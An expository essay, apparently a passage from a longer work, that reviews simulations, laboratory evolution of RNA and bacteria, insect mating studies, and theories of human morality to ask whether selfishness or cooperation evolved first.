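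Nowak and Sigmund wanted to know whether evolution would lead to this strategy. In simulations they ran in 1991 and published the next year, they started with 100 strategies that differed at random in how readily they cooperated and forgave. At first the generous strategies won. Then they discovered that Nowak's home-made random number generator had produced TFT too often. With a proper generator, ALLD won instead, and it kept winning until they added TFT as only 1 per cent of the starting population.

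With that addition, ALLD still dominated for about 100 generations, while a few TFT players survived. Once the defectors had nearly wiped out the strategies they could exploit, TFT multiplied. Generous TFT then overtook TFT because it copes better with mistakes, and it was firmly established by about generation 300.

This simulation fits Hall's account better than any other. From ALLD to TFT to Generous TFT, each successful strategy is nicer than the one before, and the last change is small. But the first change was from a random mixture to defection, a move away from cooperation. The later move towards cooperation depended on a strategy that Nowak and Sigmund had added by hand. Sigmund compares TFT to a police force that cooperation needs to get started but that later dies out. He told Discover that few real interactions are prisoner's dilemmas and that he did not want to give the impression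 that generous cooperation is the usual outcome.

### Retaliation before cooperation

TFT is nicer than ALLD, so it can be hard to tell whether its kindness or its strictness matters more to what happens next. The strictness is easier to see in a run that Kuan and Salecha (2020) describe in *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*. Each population contains 20 strategies, which are machines that move between internal states partly by chance.

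In the early generations of this run, the successful machines mostly cooperated but occasionally defected to exploit their partners. The population then became less forgiving, and defection increased. Eventually almost every machine stopped cooperating permanently after a single defection. Exploitation no longer gave an advantage, so machines that defected during mutual cooperation became rarer. The population finally settled on grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game.

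Grim trigger is nice in Axelrod's sense, since it never defects first, but it is as unforgiving as a strategy can be. The population reached it by becoming harsher, which made cooperation rarer for some time. A sequence in which each strategy is slightly nicer than the last leaves out this step, which made stable cooperation possible. The step may not have been unusual, since Kuan and Salecha found that most of the runs in which cooperation emerged ended with grim trigger.

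Kuan and Salecha tried nine combinations of rules for who reproduces and who survives, with 30 runs of each. Cooperation consistently took hold under the four combinations in which only the highest scorers survived. It failed to dominate under four others in which high scorers reproduced more but survival was random. In the ninth, a control, both reproduction and survival were random. All the runs used the same game and the same kind of strategy, so the game and the kind of strategy are not enough to guarantee that reciprocators will replace defectors.

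### Cooperation that does not last

When everyone in a population cooperates, tit-for-tat (TFT) never has to retaliate, so it has no advantage over unconditional cooperation. Unconditional cooperators can then replace TFT by chance, which lets defectors back in. Defection, reciprocity and unconditional cooperation can therefore follow one another in a cycle, and which came first depends on where in the cycle one starts counting.

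Hourigan and Eck observed this kind of instability in a run of 5,000 generations. Following Axelrod, they called a machine nice if it never defected first. The share of nice machines swung between almost none and almost all. They also measured how reliably the machines retaliated, and found that this could drift up or down while nearly every machine was nice.

As a remedy, they then turned 15 per cent of the machines into unconditional defectors in every generation, so that machines that had lost the ability to retaliate would do worse. In the run they present, the share of nice machines became stable after about 1,700 generations. The defectors protected cooperation because they were always present, and would not have helped if they had only come first. In some other runs with the same treatment, nice machines never appeared.

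A more drastic reversal can happen if the game itself evolves. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2014) simulated populations of 100 players who played the donation game repeatedly and remembered only the previous round. At first, helping had a cost of 1 and a benefit to the partner of 3, and cooperative strategies quickly became common. Stewart and Plotkin then allowed mutations that changed the payoffs, but a larger benefit always came with a larger cost. In their main example, each extra unit of cost added 1.25 units of benefit.

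Players who cooperate with each other gain from such mutations, because the difference between benefit and cost grows. At a cost of 7 the benefit is 10.5, so mutual cooperation is worth 3.5 a round instead of 2. But the benefit falls from three times the cost to one and a half times. Selection among cooperators therefore favored larger stakes, which made defection more attractive compared with cooperation. Defectors came to dominate, and the population's average payoff often ended up lower than before.

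Stewart and Plotkin explain the collapse by counting how many strategies of each kind can resist invasion by any other strategy. By their formulas, when the benefit is three times the cost, about 71 per cent of the strategies that keep up mutual cooperation can do so, compared with 13 per cent of those that keep up mutual defection. When the benefit is one and a half times the cost, the figures are about 21 per cent for cooperation and 30 per cent for defection. A population that mutation keeps disturbing is more likely to settle on defection in the second case.

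In these runs, cooperation came before selfishness. The result depends on how costs and benefits are linked. When Stewart and Plotkin let benefits grow at no extra cost, cooperation remained stable. When they also allowed mutations that let an exploited cooperator keep part of the benefit it produced, defection took over only for a time. The game then became a snowdrift game, and the players took turns cooperating.

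### Extortion as a route to cooperation

An extortionate strategy cooperates often enough to make cooperating with it worthwhile, but it always keeps the larger share of the gain. If the extortion factor is 1.5 and the partner averages 2 points a round above the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner averages 3 points above it. The partner can lower the extortioner's score only by lowering its own.

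Extortioners do badly once they are common. Two of them cannot both gain one and a half times as much as the other, so neither gains anything, and they do no better than two defectors. An extortioner also gets the same payoff as a defector it plays against. A player who always defects never gets less than the payoff for mutual defection, and its partner never gets more, so only equal payoffs satisfy the extortioner's rule. Extortioners can therefore spread among defectors by chance, much as reciprocators do in Chavalarias's model.

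Extortioners may therefore help cooperation evolve. An unconditional cooperator surrounded by defectors loses payoff by helping and gets nothing back. Surrounded by extortioners, it still gets less than its partners, but it gains something. Szolnoki and Perc (2014) observed cooperators benefiting from this in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*. They placed players on a grid where each met only its neighbours, and allowed five strategies: unconditional cooperation, defection, TFT, extortion, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned enough and otherwise changes it.

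Szolnoki and Perc started with a grid full of win-stay, lose-shift players, who cooperate with each other, and set the temptation to defect fairly high. After five time steps, defectors had appeared. After ten, so had extortioners and tit-for-tat players, who spread among the defectors by chance. By step 30, unconditional cooperators were increasing where extortioners had gathered. The five strategies continued to coexist, and these invasions kept recurring.

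The sequence began with a breakdown of cooperation, but from the defectors onwards it looks like part of Hall's ladder, with extortion as a rung only slightly nicer than defection. It happened only when players could try strategies that none of their neighbours used and tended to keep the ones that brought higher payoffs. When players could only imitate their neighbours, extortioners and unconditional cooperators died out. If the temptation to defect was high enough, the remaining strategies then replaced one another in a cycle: TFT invaded defectors, win-stay, lose-shift invaded TFT, and defectors invaded win-stay, lose-shift.

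Szolnoki and Perc report that earlier researchers studied populations without neighbourhoods and found that extortioners could prevail only when the population was very small or when the two players came from separate populations. So extortion can help cooperation begin, but only under rather special conditions.

### Programs that have to copy themselves

In all these simulations, the computer copies a successful strategy automatically. Real organisms have to use some of their resources to reproduce, and so do the programs in *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026). The simulation starts with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old microprocessor, so none of them can be relied on to copy itself at the start.

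Two programs meet by sharing a 64-byte memory. Each receives 24 units of energy for the meeting and keeps what it has saved from earlier ones. Every instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy executes more of the instructions. A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's half of the memory. It can also take energy from its partner with the STEAL instruction, which wastes a fifth of what it takes.

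Jha and colleagues count a program as cooperative if it does not steal while copying itself. This is a much weaker sense of cooperation than in the prisoner's dilemma, because even a cooperative program destroys its partner by overwriting it. They acknowledge that cooperative in this sense does not mean harmless. A cooperative program does, however, leave the energy intact for the new copy to use.

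When programs met at random and all received the same energy, self-copying programs evolved and stealing settled at low levels. Jha and colleagues describe no earlier stage in which stealing was widespread. This result is hard to compare with Axelrod's, which it seems to contradict, because the random starting populations were so different. Axelrod's random strategies defected half the time, but Jha's random programs could hardly steal at all until mutation or copying supplied the means. STEAL consists of two particular bytes in a row, and 16,384 random programs contain only about eight such pairs.

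In another set of runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL a single byte so that it could arise more easily. A random population would then contain about 2,000 copies of it. Programs that stole ended up as about a fifth of the population on average.

Stealing sometimes increased later in a run. In one experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing sums, and could earn more by solving a joint problem with their partner. Stealing rose while the more complex programs needed for the joint problem were evolving, then fell again. In a variant where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. So a run that did not begin with stealing can still have a selfish phase in the middle, or stealing can spread and remain common.

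Stealing usually stayed low partly because it can starve both programs. Two programs with no savings have 48 units between them, and a compact program needs about 11 writes to copy itself. If it steals with every write, each write uses one unit plus the fifth of the stolen energy that is wasted. The pair runs out of energy before the copy is complete if each theft takes more than about 17 units. In runs without mutation, stealing did become much less common when thefts rose from 16 units to 32. The runs with the single-byte instruction were less orderly, since stealers made up 8 per cent of the population when a theft took 24 units but 30 per cent when it took 64. A program that steals 64 units once and then copies itself does not necessarily starve, which may partly explain the difference.

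Jha and colleagues use a simpler model to argue that the result depends on when players' energy is compared, as well as on waste. Players always cooperate or always defect, and the one with more energy is more likely to replace the other. Defectors take over when the comparison includes what they have just taken from their partners, but cooperators take over when it includes only what players had before they met, because cooperators have saved more from earlier meetings with each other. When players can also inherit different rules about this timing, cooperators take over in games where mutual defection destroys energy or leaves it unchanged, and remain a substantial part of the population even where it produces energy. These populations begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and the players meet at random and remember nothing, so cooperation needs neither clustering nor reciprocity.

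### What the runs imply for the moral ladder

Hall's claim about small steps depends heavily on how one measures a step, as Axelrod's 70 genes illustrate. A strategy that defects after every possible history behaves the same whatever its six opening genes are, so those genes could happen to describe three rounds of mutual cooperation. If one mutation then changes its move after three such rounds from D to C, it becomes a grim trigger strategy. Two of these mutants cooperate for all 151 moves and score 453 each, compared with 151 each for two defectors. Against a defector, the mutant cooperates only on the first move and scores one point less than the original strategy would.

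This is the smallest possible genetic step, and it barely changes how the mutant treats the residents, since it cooperates with them on only one move in 151. But it is the largest possible change in how mutants treat each other. Hall's "slightly nicer" may be true of most newcomers that spread among defectors, but only because a strategy that cooperated with defectors much more often would usually fail. That doesn't mean cooperation has to increase gradually.

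His other claim was that later strategies would fail if someone put them back into earlier populations, and Generous TFT supports it. In a long game against ALLD, Generous TFT averages two thirds of a point a round, while defectors earn 1 from each other. If players meet at random, Generous TFT outscores ALLD only when it makes up more than a third of the population. TFT needs only a very small share. Nowak and Sigmund's generous players depended on TFT to reduce the number of defectors first.

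Hourigan and Eck came close to testing the claim directly, and their result counts against it. They simulated twelve populations arranged in a ring, adding defectors in each generation. When the populations were isolated, nice machines became established in some and never appeared in others. When neighbouring populations regularly exchanged a few members, nice machines became stable in one population by generation 80, then in its neighbours, and in the last of the twelve by generation 800. Migrants from more cooperative populations were not "eaten alive" in less cooperative ones. However, Hourigan and Eck ran the simulation only once with migration and once without, and the receiving populations may already have cooperated a good deal without being strictly nice. Still, these migrants had evolved among defectors and could retaliate, and Hall's claim is least plausible for such strategies.

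A random start does not make a simulation neutral about whether selfishness or cooperation comes first, because the programmer still decides what a random string does. Axelrod's random strings produced many players who cooperated regardless of what their partners did, and defectors flourished by exploiting them. Nowak and Sigmund's random strategies included so few strict reciprocators that cooperation recovered only after the researchers added some. Random Z80 code contained hardly any instructions to steal. A selfish phase appeared in simulations that started with many indiscriminate cooperators and few reciprocators, and neither condition follows from natural selection itself.

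## Laboratory evolution of molecules and microbes

Researchers who evolve real molecules or bacteria choose the starting population and the conditions, as programmers do, but the mutants that appear depend on chemistry and genetics. Researchers can keep samples from each stage to find out whether cooperators or cheats appeared first and which descended from which.

### Parasites of a self-copying RNA

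The simplest cheats are molecules. In one well-known account of the origin of life, self-copying molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, came before cells. *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) follows the evolution of an RNA about 2,000 units long that carries the gene for a replicase, an enzyme that copies RNA. The experiment began with identical copies of this RNA in tiny water droplets suspended in oil, along with protein-making machinery from the bacterium *E. coli*. The machinery reads the gene and makes the replicase, which copies the RNA.

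Each round lasted five hours. The researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard, so that droplets merged and split again. An RNA that multiplied less than fivefold in a round therefore became rarer. The experiment ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours, and the first 120 rounds were part of earlier studies.

Copying errors sometimes delete part of the replicase gene. The shortened RNA keeps the two ends that the enzyme recognises, so the enzyme still copies it, but the RNA can no longer supply any enzyme. Researchers call such an RNA a parasite and the full-length RNA its host. The parasite is a cheat in the strict sense, and in this system it cannot arise before the host, because it is a piece of a host and needs a host nearby to be copied.

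If all the RNA floated in one solution, parasites could use every host's enzyme and take over. In droplets that happen to contain no parasites, only the hosts and their copies benefit from the enzyme. The droplets thus produce a kind of assortment, which Mizuuchi and colleagues suggest helped the hosts survive.

The numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell irregularly at first. In roughly the last 50 rounds, three lineages of hosts and two of parasites coexisted fairly steadily. To find out which RNAs copied which, the researchers let one host make its enzyme, stopped further protein production, and then measured how well the enzyme copied each of the others. At round 120, each of the two main hosts relied on its own enzyme. By round 228, one host's enzyme copied all five RNAs, including both parasites.

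Mizuuchi and colleagues call this host cooperative because it benefits the others, but they note that the network contains no direct reciprocation. Much of the dependence between members comes from competition. In their simulations, each parasite held back one host more than another, so removing either parasite allowed one host to drive out its rival. A parasite can therefore help a cooperative host survive by holding back that host's competitor.

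When the researchers started again with one RNA from each of the five lineages, four persisted for at least 22 rounds and the fifth soon disappeared. Two repeats of the long experiment also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites. But both repeats began with droplets taken from the main experiment after about 75 rounds, so they are not independent evidence about its early rounds.

A follow-up, *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity*, used simulations and experiments to compare small networks. In networks with one parasite and one or two hosts, all the members could persist under a wider range of conditions than in other combinations. This suggests that a single host first acquires a parasite and then a second host. Cheats would then appear after the first kind of cooperator but before the second.

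Cooperating RNAs can also become a single molecule. In *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023) evolved such a molecule from RNAs that had been copied separately. The combined molecule takes longer to copy because it is longer, but its two genes stay together when a droplet divides.

All of these experiments began with an RNA that researchers had built, whose enzyme would copy any suitable RNA in the same droplet. The RNA therefore benefited other molecules as well as itself from the first round. The experiments don't establish whether the earliest replicators on Earth produced anything similar.

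### Selfish and cooperative ribozymes

In 2012, Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues made selfish and cooperative molecules compete directly. They used a ribozyme, an RNA that speeds up a chemical reaction as an enzyme does. This ribozyme is about 200 units long and can assemble itself from fragments. Each assembled ribozyme then helps to join more fragments, and a short guide sequence determines which fragments it recognises.

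*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes the cooperative version. The researchers divided the ribozyme in two at three different places to make three pairs of fragments. They changed the guide and target sequences so that each ribozyme helped to assemble the next kind in a cycle but did little to assemble its own kind. The selfish ribozymes could assemble only their own kind.

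Selfish ribozymes grew faster than cooperative ones when the two were grown separately. When Vaidya and colleagues mixed them, the cooperative network grew faster, and the selfish ribozymes became part of it, according to *Hypercycle*, an article on the theory of cooperating replicators.

This is the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma, where defectors do worse than cooperators when the two kinds are kept apart but gain when they meet. The selfish ribozymes were not cheats, since they were self-sufficient and did not depend on the cooperators. The experiment shows that a cooperative network can outgrow self-sufficient molecules, but it is weaker evidence about whether such a network can withstand parasites.

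The result is also not evidence about whether selfishness or cooperation came first, because the researchers designed both kinds of molecule and supplied the fragments. It probably doesn't hold for every set of molecules either. In *Prebiotic RNA Network Formation*, Mathis, Ramprasad and colleagues (2017) modelled groups of three variants of the same ribozyme. The reaction rates measured for this ribozyme favoured cooperation, but other distributions of rates favoured it less.

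### A cheat that became a cooperator

When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives by cooperating. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains that only a small minority of them become spores, and the others die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheats, make few spores by themselves but more than their share in a group with normal cells. They can spread so far that the population crashes.

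In 2006, Francesca Fiegna, Gregory Velicer and colleagues reported an exception after mixing normal cells with cheats that could not form spores without them. In most populations, the cheats took over and then everything died because too few normal cells remained to start making spores. But in one population, a new strain appeared that produced more survivors than either original strain. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that the researchers named it Phoenix and traced its success to one mutation in the cheat's DNA.

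The cheats were mutants of a cooperative species, so the full order was cooperator, cheat and then a better cooperator. Live Science described the last step as a mutation turning selfish bacteria into altruistic ones, which sounds as if selfishness came first. One mutation could hardly have built the whole process of spore formation, so the cheat presumably still carried most of the necessary genes from its cooperative ancestors.

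The change from cheat to Phoenix was also a small genetic step with a large effect on behaviour, like the single mutation that can turn one of Axelrod's defectors into a grim trigger player. But the cheats were a poor route to cooperation, since most of the populations they took over died out. Hall had worried that many machine societies would fail in a similar way before one evolved a conscience, though the microbial populations that failed had begun with cooperators in them.

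*M. xanthus* can also evolve cooperation without passing through a stage of cheating. The Max Planck Society (2003) reported that Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu began with non-social strains and watched them evolve a new cooperative behaviour, swarming, in which cells spread across a surface as a group. The starting strains had no cooperators to exploit. They had probably lost an ability that their ancestors had, since the species is social. The experiment therefore shows that cooperation can evolve from a more solitary way of life, but not that the species began that way.

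*M. xanthus* cells also hunt other bacteria together. In *The Limits of Our Explanation*, the philosopher Saira Khan (2024) argues that biologists cannot yet adequately explain how group hunting survives when some cells cheat at forming spores. Khan also argues more broadly that simple games can misdescribe the problem the bacteria face and leave out their ecology and the rest of their genome. The label "defector" covers everything a player does in a two-move game, but a strain that cheats in one activity need not cheat in others.

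### Mats and the cells that destroy them

The clearest example of cooperation appearing before cheating comes from the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The microbiologist Paul Rainey completed the first experiments in the early 1990s but published them only about ten years later, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of multicellularity*. The ancestral cells, called smooth after the look of their colonies, live separately in broth. In an unshaken glass vial, they soon use up the oxygen below the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders then appear. They make so much of a sticky, cellulose-like material that daughter cells stay attached after division and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen.

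Making the glue slows growth. During the first 24 hours of competition, while food was still plentiful, wrinkly spreaders grew only about four fifths as fast as smooth cells. They succeed later because the cells in a mat are mostly close relatives and share the benefit of reaching the surface, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

Rainey's team founded new cultures with wrinkly spreaders alone and followed them for ten days. By the fifth day, mutation had produced smooth cells that no longer made glue. Some of these cells are cheats, which live in the mat and get its oxygen without helping to hold it together. In cultures that contained both wrinkly spreaders and cheats, cheats made up 24 per cent of the mat's cells by the third day. A mat like this collapsed under about 79 milligrams of glass beads, while a mat with no cheats held about 432 milligrams. Even a mat without cheats eventually becomes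 too heavy and sinks, but in the undisturbed vials cheats made this happen earlier.

The order was therefore solitary cells, then cooperators, then cheats, then collapse, after which the cooperators (wrinkly spreaders) can evolve again. The cheats descended from cooperators but closely resemble the solitary cells that lived before the mat formed, and they are cheats only because a mat is now present. When the cheats and the original solitary cells competed, Rainey's team found no significant difference in how fast they grew.

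Another trait in the same species seems to follow this order. Allison, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Extracellular enzyme production and cheating in Pseudomonas fluorescens depend on diffusion rates*, studied an enzyme that the bacteria release to digest protein outside their cells. In liquid cultures that began with equal numbers of producers and cheats, the enzyme disappeared within 20 days. It declined similarly in cultures that began with producers alone, which suggests that mutation had produced new cheats.

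### Cheats as part of a life cycle

Rainey came to think that cheats might help mats reproduce as well as harm them. A mat cannot easily reproduce by itself, because pieces that break off sink and die. But the cheats, which are smooth cells, can leave, and a later mutation can turn their descendants back into mat builders. The mat would then resemble an animal's body, and the smooth cells its reproductive cells.

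Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, tested this idea experimentally. They founded each mat from one wrinkly-spreader colony and left it to grow for six days. A line continued only if its mat was still intact at the end of that time and had produced smooth cells. They then moved the smooth cells to a new vial, where the cells had three days to produce wrinkly spreaders, one of which founded the next mat. These nine days of growth made up one generation. In a preliminary experiment with 120 lines, every line had died out by the sixth generation, usually because a mat had failed to produce smooth cells in time.

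For the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line, normally from the same population. Lines that completed the cycle reliably could therefore spread, just as fast-growing cells do. After ten generations, the evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors had, but each mat contained fewer cells. The lines had improved by producing the next type of cell earlier and more reliably, not through faster cell growth.

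The most successful line evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA-repair gene made copying errors more common in a run of seven identical DNA units. Adding one unit turned glue production off, and removing it turned production on again. The switch arose in only one line, which then took over all eight places in its population.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers removed the smooth cells at every transfer and founded each new vial with wrinkly spreaders. These lines also improved, but their cells' better growth was enough to explain it. They became slower to produce cheats. Mats could continue without cheats as long as somebody moved them to fresh vials, but only the lines that depended on both kinds of cell evolved a better way of switching between them.

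Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the opposite changes in mats and cells as a "decoupling" of fitness. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by several of the same researchers, discusses the limits of that metaphor. Part of the difficulty is measurement. The number of cells in a mat after six days is one measure of how well cells do, but a cell whose descendants found many mats may leave more descendants in the long run. So the result need not mean that cells gave up reproductive success for the group.

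To test how much the switch matters, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took the successful line and a version with the switch disabled through ten more generations. Lines with the working switch died out less often. Those without it did badly at first but improved. In wide vessels, where mats collapse more easily, a new switch evolved in them through a mutation in another repair gene. In ordinary vessels, however, the lines that began with the working switch became somewhat worse at completing the cycle.

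*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reported a three-year experiment with a similar cycle. One population switched 80 times between building mats and not building them. It evolved a repeated stretch of DNA that turned mat-building on and off, and the mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold. All four populations would have died out early without the rule that successful lines replaced failed ones.

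That rule required the lines to stay separate. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let smooth cells from different lines compete during the dispersal phase, and selection favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the mats. Here too, cooperation did better when its benefits stayed with those that produced them, but the researchers kept the lines apart. Rainey's group argues that lines could also stay separate in nature, for example in a pond where each reed supports its own mat.

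A smooth cell is a cheat when it weakens a mat, but the same cell functions like an egg when the next mat depends on it. In neither case is it following or breaking a rule. Bacteria and RNA make no judgments about one another, so these experiments do not show how any creature came to think that cheating is wrong, or to refrain from it for that reason.

### Why cheats need cooperators

*Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* defines cheating in *M. xanthus* as a relation between two strains. A cheat is worse than a cooperator at some cooperative trait but gains an advantage by exploiting the cooperator when they meet. The same mutant may therefore cheat one cooperator but not another that has evolved resistance.

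Cheating therefore could not have come before cooperation, regardless of what the experiments found. The experiments also show that the parasitic RNAs, the *M. xanthus* cheats and the smooth cells that undermine mats all arose from cooperators by mutation.

A behavior can still be older than the cheating it later makes possible. Smooth *P. fluorescens* cells made no glue before mats existed, and this did no harm. Similarly, the ALLD players at the bottom of Hall's ladder would exploit a cooperator if they met one, but there are none to exploit.

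In nature, doing nothing for others can evolve before cooperation, but selection cannot favour a special ability to exploit cooperators until cooperators exist. For example, one of the RNA parasites at round 228 could be copied only by a particular host's enzyme, a dependence that could not have evolved before that enzyme.

The argument applies only to cheats. A predator can eat an animal that has never cooperated, and a thief can take food that another animal gathered for itself. Jha and colleagues' programs could likewise steal energy from partners that had not helped them. Predation or theft, like solitary life, could therefore have come before a given form of cooperation, and the order would have to be established separately for each case.

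## Evidence from animals and human ancestry

Biologists infer the order in which social behaviours evolved in animals such as wasps and apes mostly from species alive today. Social behaviour leaves few fossils, and researchers cannot revive an ancestral wasp or ape to observe it, as microbiologists can with frozen microbes.

### How biologists reconstruct an ancestor

Biologists start with a family tree, usually one based on DNA, and mark which living species show the behaviour. Suppose two closely related bee species live in colonies, while a third, more distantly related species and a fourth, even more distant one live alone. If the common ancestor of all four lived alone, colony life had to begin only once, in the line leading to the first two. If that ancestor lived in colonies, the third and fourth lines must each have lost colony life separately. One change is a simpler history than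 two, so solitary life probably came first.

This kind of reasoning, called parsimony, can mislead when species gain and lose a behaviour easily. Maximum likelihood methods estimate how often the behaviour changes, then calculate how probable the pattern seen in today's species would be for each possible ancestor. Both methods describe the ancestor without explaining why its descendants changed.

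### Monogamy at the origin of insect colonies

In the most social insects, which biologists call eusocial, workers raise their mother's young instead of their own. Hamilton's rule suggests that this should evolve most easily when the mother mates with only one male.

A female bee, wasp or ant has a relatedness of 1/2 to her own offspring. If her mother mated once, her relatedness is 3/4 to a sister and 1/4 to a brother. This also averages 1/2 when the colony raises equal numbers of each, so selection favors giving up one offspring to raise slightly more than one extra sibling. If the mother mated equally with two males, the average drops to 3/8, and a worker must raise more than 1.33 extra siblings for each offspring she gives up. With ten males, she must raise more than about 1.8.

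The biologist E. O. Wilson doubted that relatedness mattered this much. He proposed that insects first formed groups because each member did better in a group than alone, and that close relatedness within colonies was a consequence of group life. If he was right, there is no reason to expect single mating when group life began.

Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee* reports a 2008 study in which William Hughes and colleagues compared female mating habits in 267 eusocial species of bees, wasps and ants. These insects evolved eusociality nine separate times. The researchers had data for eight of those lineages and reconstructed single mating as the ancestral state in all of them. The estimated probability of a different ancestral state was below 5 per cent in each of the eight and below half a per cent in five. Honeybee queens' habit of mating with many males evolved later.

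In a second test, researchers checked whether workers could still mate and reproduce sexually. Workers had lost this ability in every species where queens had more than two effective mates. Queens seem to have begun mating with many males only after their workers could no longer leave to found their own colonies.

The first result has an obvious weakness. Wilson told Scientific American that the study lacked data on many lineages that never became eusocial. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* explains that if nearly all the ancestral species mated singly, the ancestors of the eusocial ones would have done so too, whether or not single mating helped eusociality evolve. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma, who developed the monogamy hypothesis, defends it against newer models in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera* (2025). He objects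 that no study has found multiple mating to be more than a fringe phenomenon in several groups of bees and wasps that include simple societies. That makes the models less realistic, but it also makes single mating weaker evidence for his hypothesis. This weakness affects the second test less because it compares eusocial species with each other, and their mating habits differ.

Theorists also disagree about whether single mating is necessary for helping to evolve. Nonacs (2011), in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*, introduced helping mutations into simulated populations without helpers and found that they often spread faster when females mated with several males. Multiple mating lowered relatedness but made a brood more likely to include an offspring that became a helper. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the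 onset of eusociality* agrees that single mating is not strictly required in theory. But when its model used the growth rate measured for one paper wasp in the same study, helping could spread only under single mating.

The solitary stage matters more than the mating system for the claim that selfishness evolves first. Eusocial insects have solitary ancestors, so there was a time before colony-level cooperation. But a solitary wasp mother typically stocks a nest with food for her young, and the first workers probably redirected this care to their siblings rather than evolving from cheats. Most opportunities to cheat arose with the colony, where a worker can lay her own eggs for nestmates to raise.

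### Darwin's social instincts

Charles Darwin also began with parental care when he explained human morality in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect approached the human level.

In the first of Darwin's four stages, social instincts lead animals to enjoy company, feel sympathy and help one another. These instincts probably grew out of the affection between parents and offspring. The second stage requires memory. Hunger or anger can briefly overpower the social instincts, and once it passes, an animal that can remember what it did feels dissatisfied. Darwin's example was a bird whose urge to migrate makes it abandon its chicks. If the bird could picture them dying after it reached the south, it would feel remorse. In the third stage, language lets the community express its wishes, so members learn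 how others expect them to act. In the fourth, habit strengthens both sympathy and obedience to those expectations.

In Darwin's account, sociability precedes conscience, and selfish impulses have no special priority. They exist alongside the social instincts but are shorter-lived. His evidence was mostly anecdotal. He described a baboon that went back for a young one surrounded by dogs, and a small monkey that attacked a baboon to save its keeper. Because these stories describe single incidents, they don't show how often such animals help or look on.

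Darwin also recognised a problem that later theorists took up, which is that a man who risked his life for his tribe might leave no children to inherit his courage. He answered that tribes with many such members would defeat others, that people value praise, and that a person who helps others soon learns to expect help in return. He called this last motive a low one, but even in his account self-interest helps to spread behaviour that began with sympathy.

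### Two modern accounts

In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that human morality evolved in two steps from apes that competed for most things but felt some sympathy for relatives and friends. The first step came perhaps 400,000 years ago, when early humans could no longer find enough food alone and had to forage with partners. Anyone who took all the spoils risked having no partner next time. Partners came to care about each other's welfare and accepted standards that applied to whoever filled a given role. The second step came with modern humans, more than 100,000 years ago. Groups had become larger and competed with one another, and members began to enforce norms that applied to everyone in the group, including people they had never worked with.

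Tomasello compares the first step toward human morality to a stag hunt, so his account does not need a stage in which cheats exploit cooperators. He relies heavily on experiments that compare apes with young children, which can reveal differences between living species but not when those differences evolved. He bases the dates on the archaeology of hunting and cultural groups, which fits his account much more loosely.

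The anthropologist Christopher Boehm places domination by force before conscience and generosity beyond the family. In *Moral Origins* (2012), he reconstructs an ancestor that lived in groups where dominant individuals took food and mates by force and subordinates sometimes ganged up on them. Human hunters later became much better at ganging up, and they mocked, shunned, expelled or killed bullies and thieves. People who could control themselves escaped punishment and left more descendants. Boehm thinks conscience evolved this way, as a form of self-control guided by rules absorbed from the group. Generosity beyond the family spread afterwards, once punishment had made it harder to exploit generous people.

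Boehm's account is the closest of the three to the claim that selfishness came first. But his bullies resemble thieves more than cheats, and stopping them requires cooperation, because a subordinate who confronts a bully alone is likely to lose. Group punishment therefore has to come before the conscience it is supposed to produce.

Boehm infers the early ancestor's behaviour from what humans share with chimpanzees and bonobos, the same method that biologists apply to wasps. For the later part of his account, he draws on reports of about fifty hunter-gatherer societies that he judged most like those of the late Ice Age. These reports are good evidence that foragers widely punish bullies, but much weaker evidence that punishment changed what humans inherit, because they all describe recent people.

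### Whether chimpanzees care what a partner gets

All these accounts depend on what apes were like before human morality developed. If chimpanzees are generous when they lose nothing by it, that kind of generosity may be older than humans. In *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members* (2005), Silk, Brosnan and colleagues tested this with 18 adult chimpanzees at two American research centres.

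In experiments in Louisiana and Texas, chimpanzees pulled a rope or a hose to choose between two options. Both gave the chooser the same food, but one also delivered food to an opposite or neighbouring enclosure, which held another chimpanzee in some trials and was empty in others as a control. The seven chimpanzees in Louisiana chose the generous option 58 per cent of the time with a partner present and 56 per cent of the time alone. The eleven in Texas chose it 48 per cent of the time in both conditions. No individual chose it significantly more often with a partner present.

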